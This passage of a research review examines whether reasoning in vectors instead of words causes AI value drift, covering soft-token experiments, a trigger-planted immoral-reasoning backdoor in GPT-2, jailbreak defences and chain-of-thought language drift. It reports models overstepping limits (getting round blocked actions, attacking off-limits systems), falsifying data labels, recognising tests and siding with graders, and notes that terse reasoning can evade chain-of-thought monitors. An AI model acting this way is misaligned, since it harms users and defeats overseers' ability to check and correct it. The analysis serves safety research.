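| Llama 8B, school maths | HellaSwag | 2.34 | 2.37 | 2.35 | 2.35 |
| | ARC | 2.82 | 3.13 | 2.82 | 2.81 |
| | MMLU | 1.40 | 1.41 | 1.40 | 1.40 |
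| Qwen 3B, competition maths | HellaSwag | 2.29 | 2.30 | 2.30 | 2.29 |
| | ARC | 4.67 | 5.62 | 5.49 | 4.74 |
| | MMLU | 1.19 | 1.51 | 1.33 | 1.21 |

Training on ordinary tokens usually moved the models further from their pretraining than training on soft tokens did. The clearest effect was on ARC, where the larger Llama's loss per token on correct answers rose from 2.82 to 3.13, making each token about 27% less probable. With soft tokens, that loss didn't change. The models' accuracy hardly changed under any method, so they had become less sure of right answers without choosing more wrong ones.

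Entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads probability over possible next tokens, showed a similar pattern. In the Llama models, soft and fuzzy training left entropy during reasoning roughly unchanged, while ordinary training lowered it considerably when the models sampled. Ordinary training also made repeated attempts less varied. After ordinary training on school maths, the smaller Llama solved 72.4% of a set of competition problems at least once in 32 attempts, compared with 82% before training and 84.8% after soft training.

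Ordinary training on school maths problems made the larger Llama much worse at harder ones. Its score on school maths slipped from 82.6% to 81.2%, but its score on competition problems fell from 44.4% to 20.2%, and on harder olympiad problems from 19.6% to 3.8%. The soft and fuzzy versions kept nearly all their ability on competition and olympiad problems. This happened in only one combination of model and training set, but the three runs gave similar results.

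### Why the ordinary-token models changed more

These results are evidence against a strong form of the hypothesis. The models trained on ordinary tokens decoded every step of their reasoning, yet they ended up further from their starting point than the models trained on continuous thoughts. But it doesn't follow that continuous reasoning kept the other models closer.

The fuzzy tokens suggest that mixing isn't the reason the soft versions stayed close to the starting model. Fuzzy tokens contain almost no mixing, yet the fuzzy versions stayed about as close as the soft ones, and on ARC and MMLU the fuzzy version of Qwen stayed closer. Soft and fuzzy training both add noise, and neither samples words randomly. Noise in a model's input is a familiar regularizer because it favours solutions that still work after small disturbances, so it might have limited the change in both cases, whether the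 underlying vector was a blend or a single word.

Sampling may explain more of the difference. Before training, the smaller Llama solved 71.4% of school maths problems when it always chose the likeliest token, but only 45% when it sampled according to its probabilities, because a few unlikely tokens could ruin a solution. Training with ordinary tokens used this kind of sampling, so making unlikely tokens even less likely everywhere was an easy way to increase reward. After training on school maths, the model solved 74.3% while sampling. With soft tokens and noise, it already solved 65.2% before training, so it had less to gain from becoming more certain.

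This would account for the lower entropy, and also for the ARC results, because an overconfident model gives very low probabilities to correct answers it doesn't choose. Butt and colleagues likewise suggest that ordinary training makes the models overconfident. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the untrained Qwen model didn't show the same growth in entropy while sampling, and ordinary training still changed it more. Training with ordinary tokens at a lower sampling temperature, or adding the same noise to sampled words, would help separate these causes.

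Soft training may also have changed the models less because they learned less from it, but that isn't enough to explain the result either. After training on competition maths, the smaller Llama's score on such problems rose from 38% to 49.1% with ordinary tokens and to 44.5% with soft ones. The fuzzy version reached 48.5%, yet stayed as close to the starting model on ARC as the soft version did.

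The training objective that Butt and colleagues give has no KL penalty to keep the models close to their starting point, so the comparison is a fair test of what decoding does by itself. A penalty might have kept the ordinary-token models much closer, but that effect would not have come from decoding.

### What the comparison says about reasoning outside language

A soft token is still a mixture of word embeddings, and pretrained models tend to treat it as the most likely word in the mixture. Butt and colleagues also sharpened the probabilities before mixing, which gave that word even more weight. Their models were probably still reasoning more or less in words, with some blending of other words at each step.

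After training on soft tokens, which are mixtures of words, the models generally did best when they reasoned in ordinary tokens. The smaller Llama, trained with soft tokens on school maths, solved 77.2% of such problems when it reasoned in words and 74.5% when it reasoned in soft tokens without noise. Redwood Research had objected to soft tokens partly because they can carry meanings that words don't. If these models had learned to encode such meanings in the proportions of a mixture, replacing every mixture with a single word should have lowered their scores. At this scale it didn't, although the noise used in training may have made such an encoding harder to learn.

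All three models had already been trained to follow instructions, so a model that stayed close to its starting point stayed close to an assistant that developers had shaped, and only indirectly to pretraining. The benchmarks measured the probabilities the models assigned to ordinary text about science, exams and everyday scenes. A model could keep the same probabilities on all of these and still come to treat editing the tests as an acceptable way to finish a coding job. It could also become overconfident about science questions without valuing honesty any less. The comparison is therefore evidence against the idea that decoding prevents change in general, but it provides little evidence about value drift.

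The harder case for the hypothesis is a model that feeds back its hidden states and learns from rewards. The same method would work in principle, because researchers could add noise to each hidden state and calculate its probability with the same formula, but it might be difficult in practice. When Butt and colleagues kept soft tokens but moved the noise from the embeddings to the final hidden state, training stopped helping, and the smaller Llama's score on school maths fell from 71% to 68%. Coconut can also collapse, even when it learns from written solutions. To keep such a model stable, researchers might have to tie its vectors to written steps, as Wei and colleagues did, or penalise drift. They would then have to work out whether the vectors themselves or these measures kept the model close to its starting point.

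## Do a model's values change when it reasons without words?

Nobody seems to have trained one copy of a model to reason in words and another to reason in vectors, then compared their values. People who build latent reasoners have mostly measured accuracy in maths and logic. Ramjee (2026) points out in *Ulterior Motives* that the papers introducing Coconut, CODI and Huginn (a recurrent-depth model) contain no safety evaluations. The closest evidence comes from a small model that Ramjee trained to reason immorally, from methods that train safety reasoning into vectors, and from a commercial model whose design OpenAI hasn't published.

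### Immoral reasoning planted in a small model

Ramjee built the MoralChain benchmark from 12,000 short stories about social situations. Each story gives a person's aim, a norm that applies, and a moral and an immoral way to act. For each story, GPT-4o wrote two five-step lines of reasoning. The moral one considers the norm and ends with the moral action. The immoral one considers deception and harmful options, but can end with either action.

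Ramjee then trained GPT-2 (124 million parameters) using Coconut's method, which replaces the written steps with vectors one stage at a time. The training also used two new trigger tokens. The arming trigger accompanied immoral reasoning, and the release trigger allowed that reasoning to end in an immoral action. The last column of the table shows how the trained model behaved on 1,000 new stories.

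| Triggers in the prompt | Reasoning in training | Action in training | Share of training examples | Moral actions in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Moral | Moral | 40% | 94.2% |
| Arming only | Immoral | Moral | 20% | 91.7% |
| Release only | Moral | Moral | 20% | 93.8% |
| Both | Immoral | Immoral | 20% | 12.4% |

GPT-4o judged the actions and agreed with known labels about 92% of the time, so the small differences among the first three rows mean little.

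With the arming trigger alone, the model acted well, but it is harder to establish whether it was also reasoning badly. Ramjee counts its reasoning as misaligned if adding the release trigger would lead to an immoral action, which avoids interpreting the vectors. But adding the trigger changes the prompt, so the model computes new vectors. The test therefore shows that the arming trigger makes the model ready to act immorally, but not that the vectors behind a moral action contained an immoral plan.

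Ramjee looked for evidence in the vectors with a probe, a simple classifier that weights and adds up a vector's numbers. Ramjee trained the probe to tell runs with both triggers from runs with only the release trigger, then tested it on runs with only the arming trigger and runs with no trigger, where the model's actions were nearly the same. The probe's accuracy fell at every step, from 89.4% on the first latent vector to 58.3% on the sixth; guessing would give 50%. Ramjee interprets this as the model planning something immoral early on and then suppressing it.

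In both comparisons, only one side had the arming trigger. A simpler explanation is therefore that the probe may have detected only a trace of that token, which faded as the model went on. However, Ramjee found that the release trigger alone hardly moved the vectors, so a trigger doesn't always leave a strong trace. A better control would be a harmless trigger that the model has to remember, such as a trigger for answering in capital letters.

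The training procedure might also explain the fading. By the last stage, vectors had replaced all five written steps. Most examples with only the arming trigger then scored the model only on a moral action, so any immoral content in the vectors served little purpose.

Even on Ramjee's reading, the experiment shows only that latent reasoning can hold immoral content, not that it drifts toward such content. Ramjee put that content there by pairing immoral reasoning with a moral action in a fifth of the examples. Researchers have also planted hidden triggers in models that don't reason in vectors, and Ramjee's method builds on that work. Ramjee acknowledges that misalignment that arises without a planted trigger may look different, and that a larger model may spread it more widely through its vectors.

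The first row of the table is more relevant to the hypothesis. After learning from moral reasoning in words, a model that reasoned entirely in vectors chose the moral action 94.2% of the time, so it could still learn to act morally without reasoning in words. But Ramjee didn't train a GPT-2 that kept its reasoning in words, so we can't tell whether that would have worked better. The moral behaviour also came from fine-tuning, and the experiment didn't measure what GPT-2 favoured beforehand.

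### Training safety reasoning into vectors

Researchers can also train latent steps to carry good reasoning. *Resolving the Security-Auditability Dilemma with Auditable Latent Chain-of-Thought Alignment* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) does this in three models of seven to eight billion parameters, using a method called ALCA.

Two problems with written safety reasoning motivated the work. When a model reasoned in writing about whether a request was harmful, the success rate of general jailbreaks (prompts designed to obtain harmful help) fell from 58.2% to 15.1%. But attackers who could read the reasoning used it to improve their prompts, and the model sometimes copied harmful details from its reasoning into its answer.

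ALCA therefore moves only the safety reasoning into vectors. After each written step, a small classifier reads one of the model's hidden states and predicts whether the next step will be about safety. If so, the model reasons as Coconut does for a fixed number of passes and then returns to writing. Training minimises

L = ‖zₙ − z\*‖² + λ L_later + β L_decode

The first term pulls the last latent vector, zₙ, toward z\*, the hidden state of a teacher model that has just read the same safety reasoning in words. L_later is the error in predicting the harmless text that follows. L_decode is the error in writing out the safety reasoning from the model's own vectors, which the model does only when given a special key vector.

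The table shows the average success rate of four kinds of jailbreak.

| Model | No defence | Written safety reasoning | Written, but hidden from the attacker | ALCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 50.9% | 16.1% | 11.7% | 7.4% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 75.7% | 29.4% | 22.7% | 13.2% |
| Qwen2, 7 billion | 48.0% | 19.5% | 12.7% | 6.5% |

The last two columns are the fairest comparison, because the attacker can't read the safety reasoning in either case, and ALCA still did better. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the model having no harmful words to copy, so it may not mean the model was more committed to refusing. Even so, the vectors guided the model's answers at least as well as written reasoning did.

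This is evidence against the idea that only words can carry norms from one step to the next. However, the norms originally came from words, since the teacher's hidden state summarised a written argument. Resistance to jailbreaks is also only a small part of a model's values. And ALCA doesn't include outcome-based reinforcement learning, so these results can't show whether the safety reasoning would persist once training rewarded something else.

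One of the paper's side experiments separates drift in a model's vectors from drift in its values. With all the terms in place, text decoded from the vectors closely matched what the model wrote when it had to reason in words, with an average similarity of 0.96 out of 1. When the researchers dropped the term for later text, the model still learned to resist attacks, but partway through training its vectors moved away from anything the decoder could translate, and the decoded text stopped matching. The model's refusals remained, but a researcher who saw only the garbled translations might have concluded that its values had changed.

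*Contrastive Reasoning Alignment* (2026) takes a related approach. The model still reasons in words, but training also rewards safe hidden states. The reward is a weighted sum of a safety score for the final hidden state, a safety score for the text, and a bonus when the two agree. The paper offers a proof that this eliminates "superficial safety alignment", meaning safe answers that follow unsafe hidden states, much like Ramjee's model with only the arming trigger. The proof assumes, among other things, that training settles on a local optimum. In practice, the result also depends on the scoring network, because a model could learn to produce hidden states that score well without becoming any safer.

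### GPT-6 Astra's better behaviour and briefer reasoning

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is the closest thing to a test in a leading commercial model, but it is a poor test. The claim that it uses recurrent depth comes from *The Information*. Kahn (2026), in *Fortune*, repeats the claim as fact and writes that OpenAI researchers said the company had limited the technique to keep the model's reasoning legible. This would confirm the claim, but Kahn is paraphrasing the researchers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's account of its safety tests, mentions "any architectural changes" when discussing written reasoning but doesn't describe them. The firmest public statement is still Pachocki's comparison of Astra's depth with GPT-4's.

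Kahn also describes looped transformers as producing no natural language except the final answer, which isn't true of Astra. OpenAI's system card quotes and analyses Astra's chains of thought. Astra decodes its reasoning to tokens, as its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol does, so comparing the two models doesn't compare reasoning in words with reasoning in vectors. Several experts Kahn interviewed were less worried about Astra's own reasoning than about the precedent, since other companies might take the technique further.

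Astra can work out more than Sol before writing anything. On competition maths without written reasoning, the UK's AI Security Institute measured a time horizon of 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for Sol, although Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. If reasoning outside words pulled a model's values away from human norms, we might expect Astra to behave worse than Sol.

It behaved better in most of OpenAI's tests. The first row of the table comes from OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, and the others come from the system card.

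| What the test counted | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted outcomes in computer-use tasks | 22.0% | 2.4% |
| Unwanted outcomes in simulated workplaces | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Attempts to get round a warning or a blocked action | 64% | 19% |
| Attacks on an off-limits system when the assigned task was nearly impossible | 55.4% | 0% |
| False data labels in a research task, tested by Apollo Research | 36% | 0.17% |
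| Serious misbehaviour in replayed coding tasks | 0.135% | 0.063% |

The computer-use tests counted actions such as unauthorised payments and leaks of private data. Anthropic's Claude Fable, like Astra, improved a lot between versions. On the same benchmark, its rate of such actions fell from 18.3% in Fable 5 to 9.5% in Fable 5.1.

Astra seems to have responded to a moral reason in Apollo's labelling task. It falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 ordinary runs, but in none of 20,000 runs where the prompt explained the harm false labels would cause. But when questioned afterwards, it sometimes repeated its false claims.

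Over the same period, the model's written reasoning became less informative. OpenAI found that Astra's chain of thought revealed less about its behaviour than Sol's did, mostly because Astra writes less and sometimes writes nothing. The gap largely closed when Astra wrote at length, but not on every task. In some cases, information that OpenAI had planted in the task changed Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave an unrelated justification. This makes the model's values harder to check, but it doesn't show that the values themselves changed.

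### Why the Astra comparison can't settle the question

OpenAI changed much more than Astra's architecture. According to its *Safety overview* (2026), the alignment work covered everything from the mix of pretraining data to grading in reinforcement learning. In an update before the launch, OpenAI also said that training Astra to respect safety restrictions was one of its responses to the July 2026 incident in which its agents attacked Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI had not trained Astra directly for the off-limits system test in the table, which was new, but it had penalised cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks. If unwritten reasoning did make Astra's values worse, this extra training could easily have outweighed the effect.

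Greater ability could also improve the scores. In the workplace tests, the instructions were ambiguous and the files or accounts were easy to confuse. A model that understands such a task better will send fewer emails to the wrong person, even if it gives privacy no more weight.

Astra may also have behaved well partly because it recognised the tests. In 41.1% of samples from Apollo's tests, it wrote that it might be under evaluation, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning setting. Given these rates, and because testing lasted only three days, Apollo doesn't consider the low rate of misbehaviour substantial evidence either way.

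OpenAI's replay of 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff was more realistic. Astra mentioned being evaluated in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for Sol. Excluding the tasks where either model mentioned it barely changed Astra's advantage, but this check misses tasks where a model suspected an evaluation without writing it down.

Another weakness of the replay is that OpenAI identified misbehaviour with a monitor that judged the model's chain of thought. A model that writes less about what it is doing could get fewer flags for the same behaviour, so the fall in serious flags from 73 to 34 may partly reflect Astra's briefer reasoning. This problem affects the computer-use results less because they count what the model did. Astra received more flags than Sol in one category of the replay, searching for login credentials.

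The UK's AI Security Institute found worse behaviour when it gave Astra very difficult security challenges in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs. When they ruled it out more explicitly, this fell to 2 of 500. In a subset of the riskier runs, Astra always considered in writing what it was allowed to do, but still often went beyond it. In these runs at least, putting the relevant norm into words didn't ensure that Astra followed it. Astra also often considered that the environment might be simulated, so the institute is unsure how it would act in a real one.

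On the whole, the comparison with Sol counts against the strong prediction that a model able to do more reasoning without words must behave visibly worse, but it doesn't rule out a weaker effect hidden by better training. To measure such an effect, OpenAI would need two versions of Astra trained with the same data and rewards but different amounts of recurrence.

### Could reasoning in vectors make alignment easier?

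Some people argue that latent reasoning could improve a model's values because developers could train the model on good answers alone. Suppose developers want a model to think carefully before advising someone whose friend has lied to them. No program can check such advice, so developers usually score it with a reward model, and the model being trained may learn to give advice that scores well without being good.

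An alternative is to collect good advice written by people and train the model to predict it. This works for a model that answers immediately. But the examples don't include the thinking that led to the advice, and if the model reasons in words first, gradients can't pass back through the sampled tokens to improve that reasoning. They can pass through vectors. For a question q, a good answer a and latent vectors z₁ to z_K, training minimises

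L = −log p(a | q, z₁, …, z_K)

Nobody scores the model's own answers, so it has no grader to deceive. The last stage of Coconut's training already works this way, though it uses maths and logic problems.

The main objection is that a model can pursue nearly the same goal in words. It can sample a written chain of thought c and receive log p(a | q, c) as its reward, which again needs no separate grader. If π(c | q) is the model's probability of writing that chain, the gradient of the average reward is

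E[∇ log p(a | q, c) + log p(a | q, c) ∇ log π(c | q)]

The first part makes the good answer more probable after the chain the model wrote, and the second makes the more helpful chains more probable. With vectors, the feedback is more detailed because each coordinate gets its own correction, whereas a written chain gets a single number for the whole attempt.

Defenders of the idea reply that speed matters in practice, since developers who find the written version too slow will go back to reward models. That is reasonable, but it doesn't show that a model trained through vectors would end up with better values than one that learned to predict the same answers through words. No experiment seems to have compared the two.

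Another difficulty is that good answers can come from bad reasoning. A model might give honest advice because it gives weight to honesty in its reasoning, or only because it has learned what people who write training examples tend to say. Models of these two kinds could act very differently in an unfamiliar situation, just as Ramjee's model acted differently when the release trigger appeared. Developers who can read a chain of thought can supervise some of the reasoning as well as the answer, though they risk teaching the model to write reasoning that merely looks good.

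The method also works poorly when many answers are equally good. If a model is asked for a short story idea, the training example contains only one of thousands it could choose. A model that settles on a different idea and develops it well will give the example a low probability, so training discourages it from settling on any one idea. Moral advice is less open-ended than fiction, but two wise people may still give the same friend different advice.

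Long chains of vectors are also hard to train because the gradient can shrink or grow at each step. Over 100 steps, shrinking by 10% per step leaves only about 0.003% of the gradient, while growing by 10% per step enlarges it nearly 14,000-fold. Developers can rescale gradients to limit this, but Coconut's collapse at five latent steps suggests that training can become unstable in far fewer steps.

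Models that act as agents would probably still need reinforcement learning. An agent that books flights or repairs software has to try actions and see what happens, and training on good written answers can't replace that. Developers could train the wordless reasoning by passing gradients through it, but rewards for results would still shape what the model does, and those rewards are the main reason to expect its values to drift.

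A second argument for latent reasoning is that training a model's answers might change its reasoning less, because vectors look less like answers than words do. When a model reasons in words, training that makes its answers sound agreeable can also change its reasoning, since it uses the same tokens for both. If each vector held a complete thought, it might also be easier to translate than a long string of compressed, half-English tokens.

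ALCA's decoder gives some support to the second part of this argument, at least for vectors that training has tied to written reasoning. But Dilgren and Wiegreffe could verify fewer of Coconut's solutions in a larger model than in GPT-2, which is evidence against the second part. The first part remains untested. One weakness is that latent reasoners such as Coconut use the same weights to think and to answer, so training that changes how the model answers can also change how it thinks.

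## Does reasoning in words drift during reinforcement learning?

In some training runs that rewarded models only for results, some words in the models' reasoning drifted from their ordinary meanings, so picking a token at every step isn't enough to anchor that reasoning. While OpenAI was training o3, for example, the model began to use several words in new senses. It also became more willing to side with whatever scored its work, against the people it worked for. Researchers disagree about how common the drift in meaning is, and the evidence that a model came to side with its scorer comes from a single run.

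### Agents that had to cooperate in English

Researchers saw this problem before reasoning models existed, in pairs of agents rewarded for cooperating. In a translation game, one agent translates a sentence into English and a second translates the English into a third language. Both earn a reward if the final translation is good, but nobody grades the English. *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (2019) found that agents trained this way drifted from normal English and became repetitive in their word choices.

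The researchers then added a reward for messages to which a language model assigned high probability. This partly preserved the grammar, but the messages overused common grammatical words and still lost their connection to the original sentences' meaning. The messages kept more of their meaning when the researchers also tied them to images. A KL penalty toward a base model resembles the reward for probable messages, since it also measures how likely a text is, not whether the model uses the words in their usual sense.

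Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, consider "pragmatic drift" the most severe kind of drift. The review *Towards More Human-like AI Communication* (2023) explains that the speaker and listener have adapted to each other, so a person interprets a message differently from how the speaker expects. A reasoning model is in a similar position because one network both writes and reads the chain of thought. If training changes both how the model uses "fine" and how it reacts to "fine", its reward need not fall.

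Two remedies reduced drift in these games. Lazaridou and colleagues let a pretrained language model propose messages and used the reward only to learn which proposal to send. Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, copied the agent, trained the copy on the task, and had the original imitate a sample of the copy's messages. Repeating this many times also improved performance. All these agents communicated in ordinary words, so using ordinary words had not been enough to prevent drift.

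### Two languages in one chain of thought

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by applying outcome-based reinforcement learning to a pretrained model, without first showing it examples of reasoning. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the model earned rewards for a correct answer and for putting its reasoning and answer between the right markers. Its accuracy on a maths contest rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese.

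DeepSeek did use a KL penalty, but a weak one with a moving reference, which it replaced about 25 times over 10,400 training steps.

For the next model, R1, DeepSeek began with thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational style. It then added a reward equal to the share of words in the chain of thought that belonged to the intended language. A chain of 1,000 words with 50 in Chinese would score 0.95 if the intended language was English. The reward made the reasoning easier to read but slightly lowered performance. It doesn't measure meaning, so a model that writes "fine" when it has found a sign error would still get the full score for English.

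Mixing languages isn't necessarily drift. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, point out that bilingual people do it too. Whether it makes reasoning illegible depends on the reader, and a bilingual reader might have no difficulty. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) scores legibility from 0 to 4 and gives a high score only if the reasoning is in the language of the prompt, on the assumption that the person who wrote the prompt will be the first to read it.

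The habit has returned in at least one later model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) includes tests by Apollo Research in which 0.55% of the model's reasoning tokens were in non-Latin script, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5 and 0.012% for a version of GPT-5.2. The foreign words often made sense in the English sentences around them, but they were more frequent when the reasoning had broken down into repetitive loops. Although the share of non-Latin script was more than thirty times GPT-5's, Apollo found that the model covertly deceived people at a low rate, comparable to GPT-5's.

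### The vocabulary of o3

The language in o3's reasoning was odder. Schoen and colleagues (2025), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, compared how often words appeared in that reasoning and in ordinary web text. "Overshadow" was up to 60,000 times as frequent in the reasoning. Words like this were more common when o3 answered hard science questions than when it was tested for scheming, so the tests don't explain them.

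A word can become more frequent without changing its meaning, so OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) also examined what certain words referred to. It tracked o3 through part of its reinforcement learning on capabilities, before any safety training. The model rarely wrote "watchers", "scoreboard" or "aggregator" early on, but it used them more often later, and a growing share of the uses referred to something outside the task's story that might be monitoring or scoring the model. The researchers needed a lot of manual reading to notice this, presumably because these are ordinary English words.

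The model also used "Redwood" for almost anything to do with evaluation, deception or alignment. Across five tests, it wrote "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI". Redwood Research works on these subjects, so the new meaning seems to have come from the old one. In another passage, the model wrote of a risk that overseers could "inspect vantage of conversation", a phrase whose meaning readers can guess but might get wrong.

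This is semantic drift, and it happened while the model was decoding every step to tokens. The best-known examples of o3's language, in which it repeats words such as "disclaim" and "illusions", may have a different cause. Researchers who have read the reasoning of earlier versions say it contained far less of this repetition. Most of the repetition seems to have come from the later safety training, which trained the model directly on examples of reasoning.

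### How much does written reasoning change?

*Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025) scored many models on how hard their reasoning was to read, with higher numbers for harder text. R1-Zero averaged 4.59 and R1 averaged 4.30, so DeepSeek's remedies made only a modest difference on this measure. QwQ averaged 3.78, and smaller models trained on R1's output averaged about 3.3.

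Sullivan and Koller note that the models did considerably worse when Jose removed the illegible passages, which suggests that the models were using them. But the gaps left in the chain of thought could also have hurt performance. Regular users of R1 say that its reasoning is usually clear, and some suspected that the companies hosting the model had garbled it. Jose's later checks indicated that hosting wasn't the whole explanation, but some readers still doubt R1's score.

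A more direct method is to compare a trained model with its earlier self. Jiao, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition maths and kept a frozen copy of the original. At each step of the trained model's reasoning, they calculated how much the two models' probabilities overlapped:

α = Σᵥ min(p_new(v), p_old(v))

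Here v runs over the vocabulary, and α is 1 when the models agree completely. On average, α was 95.7%. Much of the trained model's extra text was formatting, such as headings, bold labels and horizontal rules. These changes are far from a private language, although the run lasted only 200 steps and the original model had already learned to follow instructions.

The researchers then had the frozen copy write about half the words during training. A coin flip at each word boundary decided which model wrote next, and only the new model learned from the result. To earn rewards, the new model had to reason in a way that the frozen copy could continue. The overlap rose to 97.2%, and the new model still solved about as many problems when it worked alone (54.9% within four attempts, compared with 55.6% after ordinary training).

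A KL penalty toward the same frozen copy worked less well. At its default strength, it didn't make the reasoning more predictable to the original model. A penalty 100 times as strong did, but it also reduced the share of problems solved to 50.2%. Unlike the penalty, the remedy that worked best tested whether another reader could use the words.

### What the proofs about drift establish

Sullivan and Koller prove that outcome-based reinforcement learning puts no upper limit on language drift. They define drift as

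LD(π) = Eₓ[KL(P(z, y | x) ‖ π(z, y | x))]

where x is a question, z the reasoning, y the answer, P the distribution of what people would write and π the model. The reward depends only on y. Training can therefore move z anywhere, provided the answer stays right. Supervised fine-tuning does have a limit, because its fixed examples include the reasoning as well as the answer.

Suppose people solve a problem with one line of reasoning 10% of the time. If the model's probability of writing it falls to p, that line contributes 0.1 × ln(0.1/p) to the drift. At p = 0.000001 the contribution is about 1.15, and it grows without limit as p shrinks. If the model reaches the right answer another way, its reward doesn't change.

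By this definition, unlimited drift can mean a loss of variety as well as unreadable reasoning, so the result is less alarming than it seems. In the same example, a model that always wrote one textbook solution in perfect English would have drifted enormously, because it would have a tiny probability of writing any other human solution.

Sullivan and Koller also prove that any fixed limit on drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach. This result also depends on how drift is defined, because people sometimes give wrong answers and a model that never does has drifted from them. Sullivan and Koller argue that the result still concerns meaning. On a problem that most people get wrong, a model that wrote typical human reasoning and then the right answer would have to be using the reasoning in a new sense. That is true, but the model could instead use plain words to write a correct argument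 that few people would have thought of, so the proof doesn't establish that better answers need stranger language.

The researchers trained small Llama, Gemma and Qwen base models on school maths, using reinforcement learning in some runs and supervised fine-tuning in others. They then gave three other small models part of each chain of thought, without the question, and had them predict the final answer. For Llama and Gemma, the predictions were less accurate after reinforcement learning than after fine-tuning, even when the two versions did about equally well at the maths. For Qwen there was almost no difference.

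Qwen could already solve many of the problems before training, and much of its gain came from learning to stop after giving an answer. Sullivan and Koller conclude that drift appears when a task is new to the model and training has to find new behaviour instead of strengthening old behaviour. This is plausible but not established, because the three models differ in many other ways. Poor reasoning could also look like drift. In one of their examples, the model confuses the price of a dog with the price of grooming it, which might be a new use of words or a mistake.

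Separate runs of the same model also drifted in different directions. After reinforcement learning, copies of Llama were worse at following one another's reasoning than fine-tuned copies were, and the same was true of Gemma. If training had pushed all the copies toward the same, more efficient language, they should have become better at following one another's reasoning.

### Is drift the default?

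Researchers argued about this through 2026. One side holds that the meanings of words will shift under outcome-based training unless developers prevent it. They expect something like a person's hurried notes, which began as English but nobody else can follow, rather than an alien language invented from nothing. The reward gives the model no reason to keep its words in their usual senses, and many developers also penalise length, which encourages compression. Their main evidence is R1-Zero and the early versions of o3.

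Those on the other side regard o3 as an outlier. They argue that the reasoning of Gemini, Grok, Qwen, Kimi and DeepSeek models is much closer to ordinary English, and that some of these models are more capable than o3 or probably had more reinforcement learning. OpenAI's next few models share some of o3's odd words, but they may have learned from o3's reasoning, so they may not be independent evidence. On this view, o3's repetition came from a flaw in training and didn't help its reasoning, so better training should remove it.

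They also argue that much of what looks like a new language is an imitation of human shorthand. DeepSeek-V3.2 provides the best evidence. When it works on long puzzles about the order of events, it drops verbs from its sentences and the spaces after commas in its lists. This could look like a code the model invented to save tokens, because DeepSeek had penalised length in training.

The model's shorthand doesn't save tokens. In one puzzle whose events had animal names, it shortened "Dog" to "Dg" and "Fish" to "Fs", although each full word is one token and each abbreviation is two. Abbreviating "Cat" and "Bird" didn't change the token count. A later passage took 92 tokens with the abbreviations, compared with 89 with the full names. The model seems to have copied the habit from people, who save effort by abbreviating when they write by hand.

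The model's occasional Chinese contains similar evidence. In one chain of thought, it wrote 也不知到 instead of 也不知道 ("also don't know"). The last characters, 到 and 道, are both pronounced *dào*, so people who type Chinese by sound can easily pick the wrong one. Since the model doesn't type, it probably learned the error from their writing.

These examples are good evidence against the idea that DeepSeek-V3.2 was building a more efficient language. They aren't evidence against the kind of drift seen in o3, where "watchers" took on a new meaning without making the language more efficient. Training can also make a model's reasoning harder to read by steering it toward one kind of human writing, such as private notes, even if every abbreviation has a human source. But that source matters for the hypothesis, because reasoning that imitates people's notes may still carry some of their writers' habits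 of thought.

### Why companies' models are hard to compare

Developers often train a model's reasoning directly, so the fact that it stays readable is weak evidence that outcome-based training doesn't change the language of reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* describes both a reward for using one language and a harmlessness reward model that scored R1's reasoning along with its answer. Anthropic has said it supervised Claude's reasoning directly until recently. Newer Claude models still started from the reasoning of earlier ones, and some of their reasoning reached the graders by accident.

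| Model | Known training on the reasoning itself | What the reasoning was like |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | A required format | Hard to read, sometimes in two languages |
| R1 | Example reasoning, a language reward and a harmlessness score | Clearer, though only slightly by Jose's scores |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | A language reward and a penalty on length | Terse but mostly readable |
| o3 before safety training | None for safety | New meanings for some words |
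| o3 as released | Examples of reasoning about safety | More repetition of odd words |
| Earlier Claude models | Direct supervision | Clear English |

If Claude's reasoning is clearer than o3's, Claude may have had a better start, so that reinforcement learning never pushed it toward strange language. Or Anthropic's supervision may have corrected drift that would otherwise have appeared. The finished model would look the same either way. For most closed models, outsiders don't know what the developer did to the reasoning.

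This is also a problem for people who expect drift by default, because no observation could count against their view if they attribute every clear chain of thought to hidden supervision. Direct training also doesn't reliably make reasoning clearer, since o3's reasoning apparently became less clear. A fair test would train the same base model twice with the same tasks and task rewards, but train the reasoning directly in only one run. DeepSeek's comparison of training with and without the language reward is a narrow version of this test, and it suggests that some language mixing appears when training doesn't discourage it.

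The evidence so far indicates that outcome-based training can change what words mean in a model's reasoning, and did so in at least one leading model. In many others, the reasoning has stayed close enough to human language for people to follow, but nobody can say how much of that is due to outcome-based training and how much to other measures.

### Siding with the grader

Changes in values need a separate test. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, asked whether reinforcement learning made o3 more inclined to do things because its grader rewards them. This is usually hard to tell because graders normally reward what developers want, so helpfulness and reward-seeking produce the same behavior.

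The researchers therefore changed what the model believed. They fine-tuned two copies of one version of o3 on invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, OpenAI's grader prefers double quotation marks in code and the company's leadership prefers single ones. The other copy's documents reverse these preferences. The documents don't describe how any AI behaves, so the model can't imitate one.

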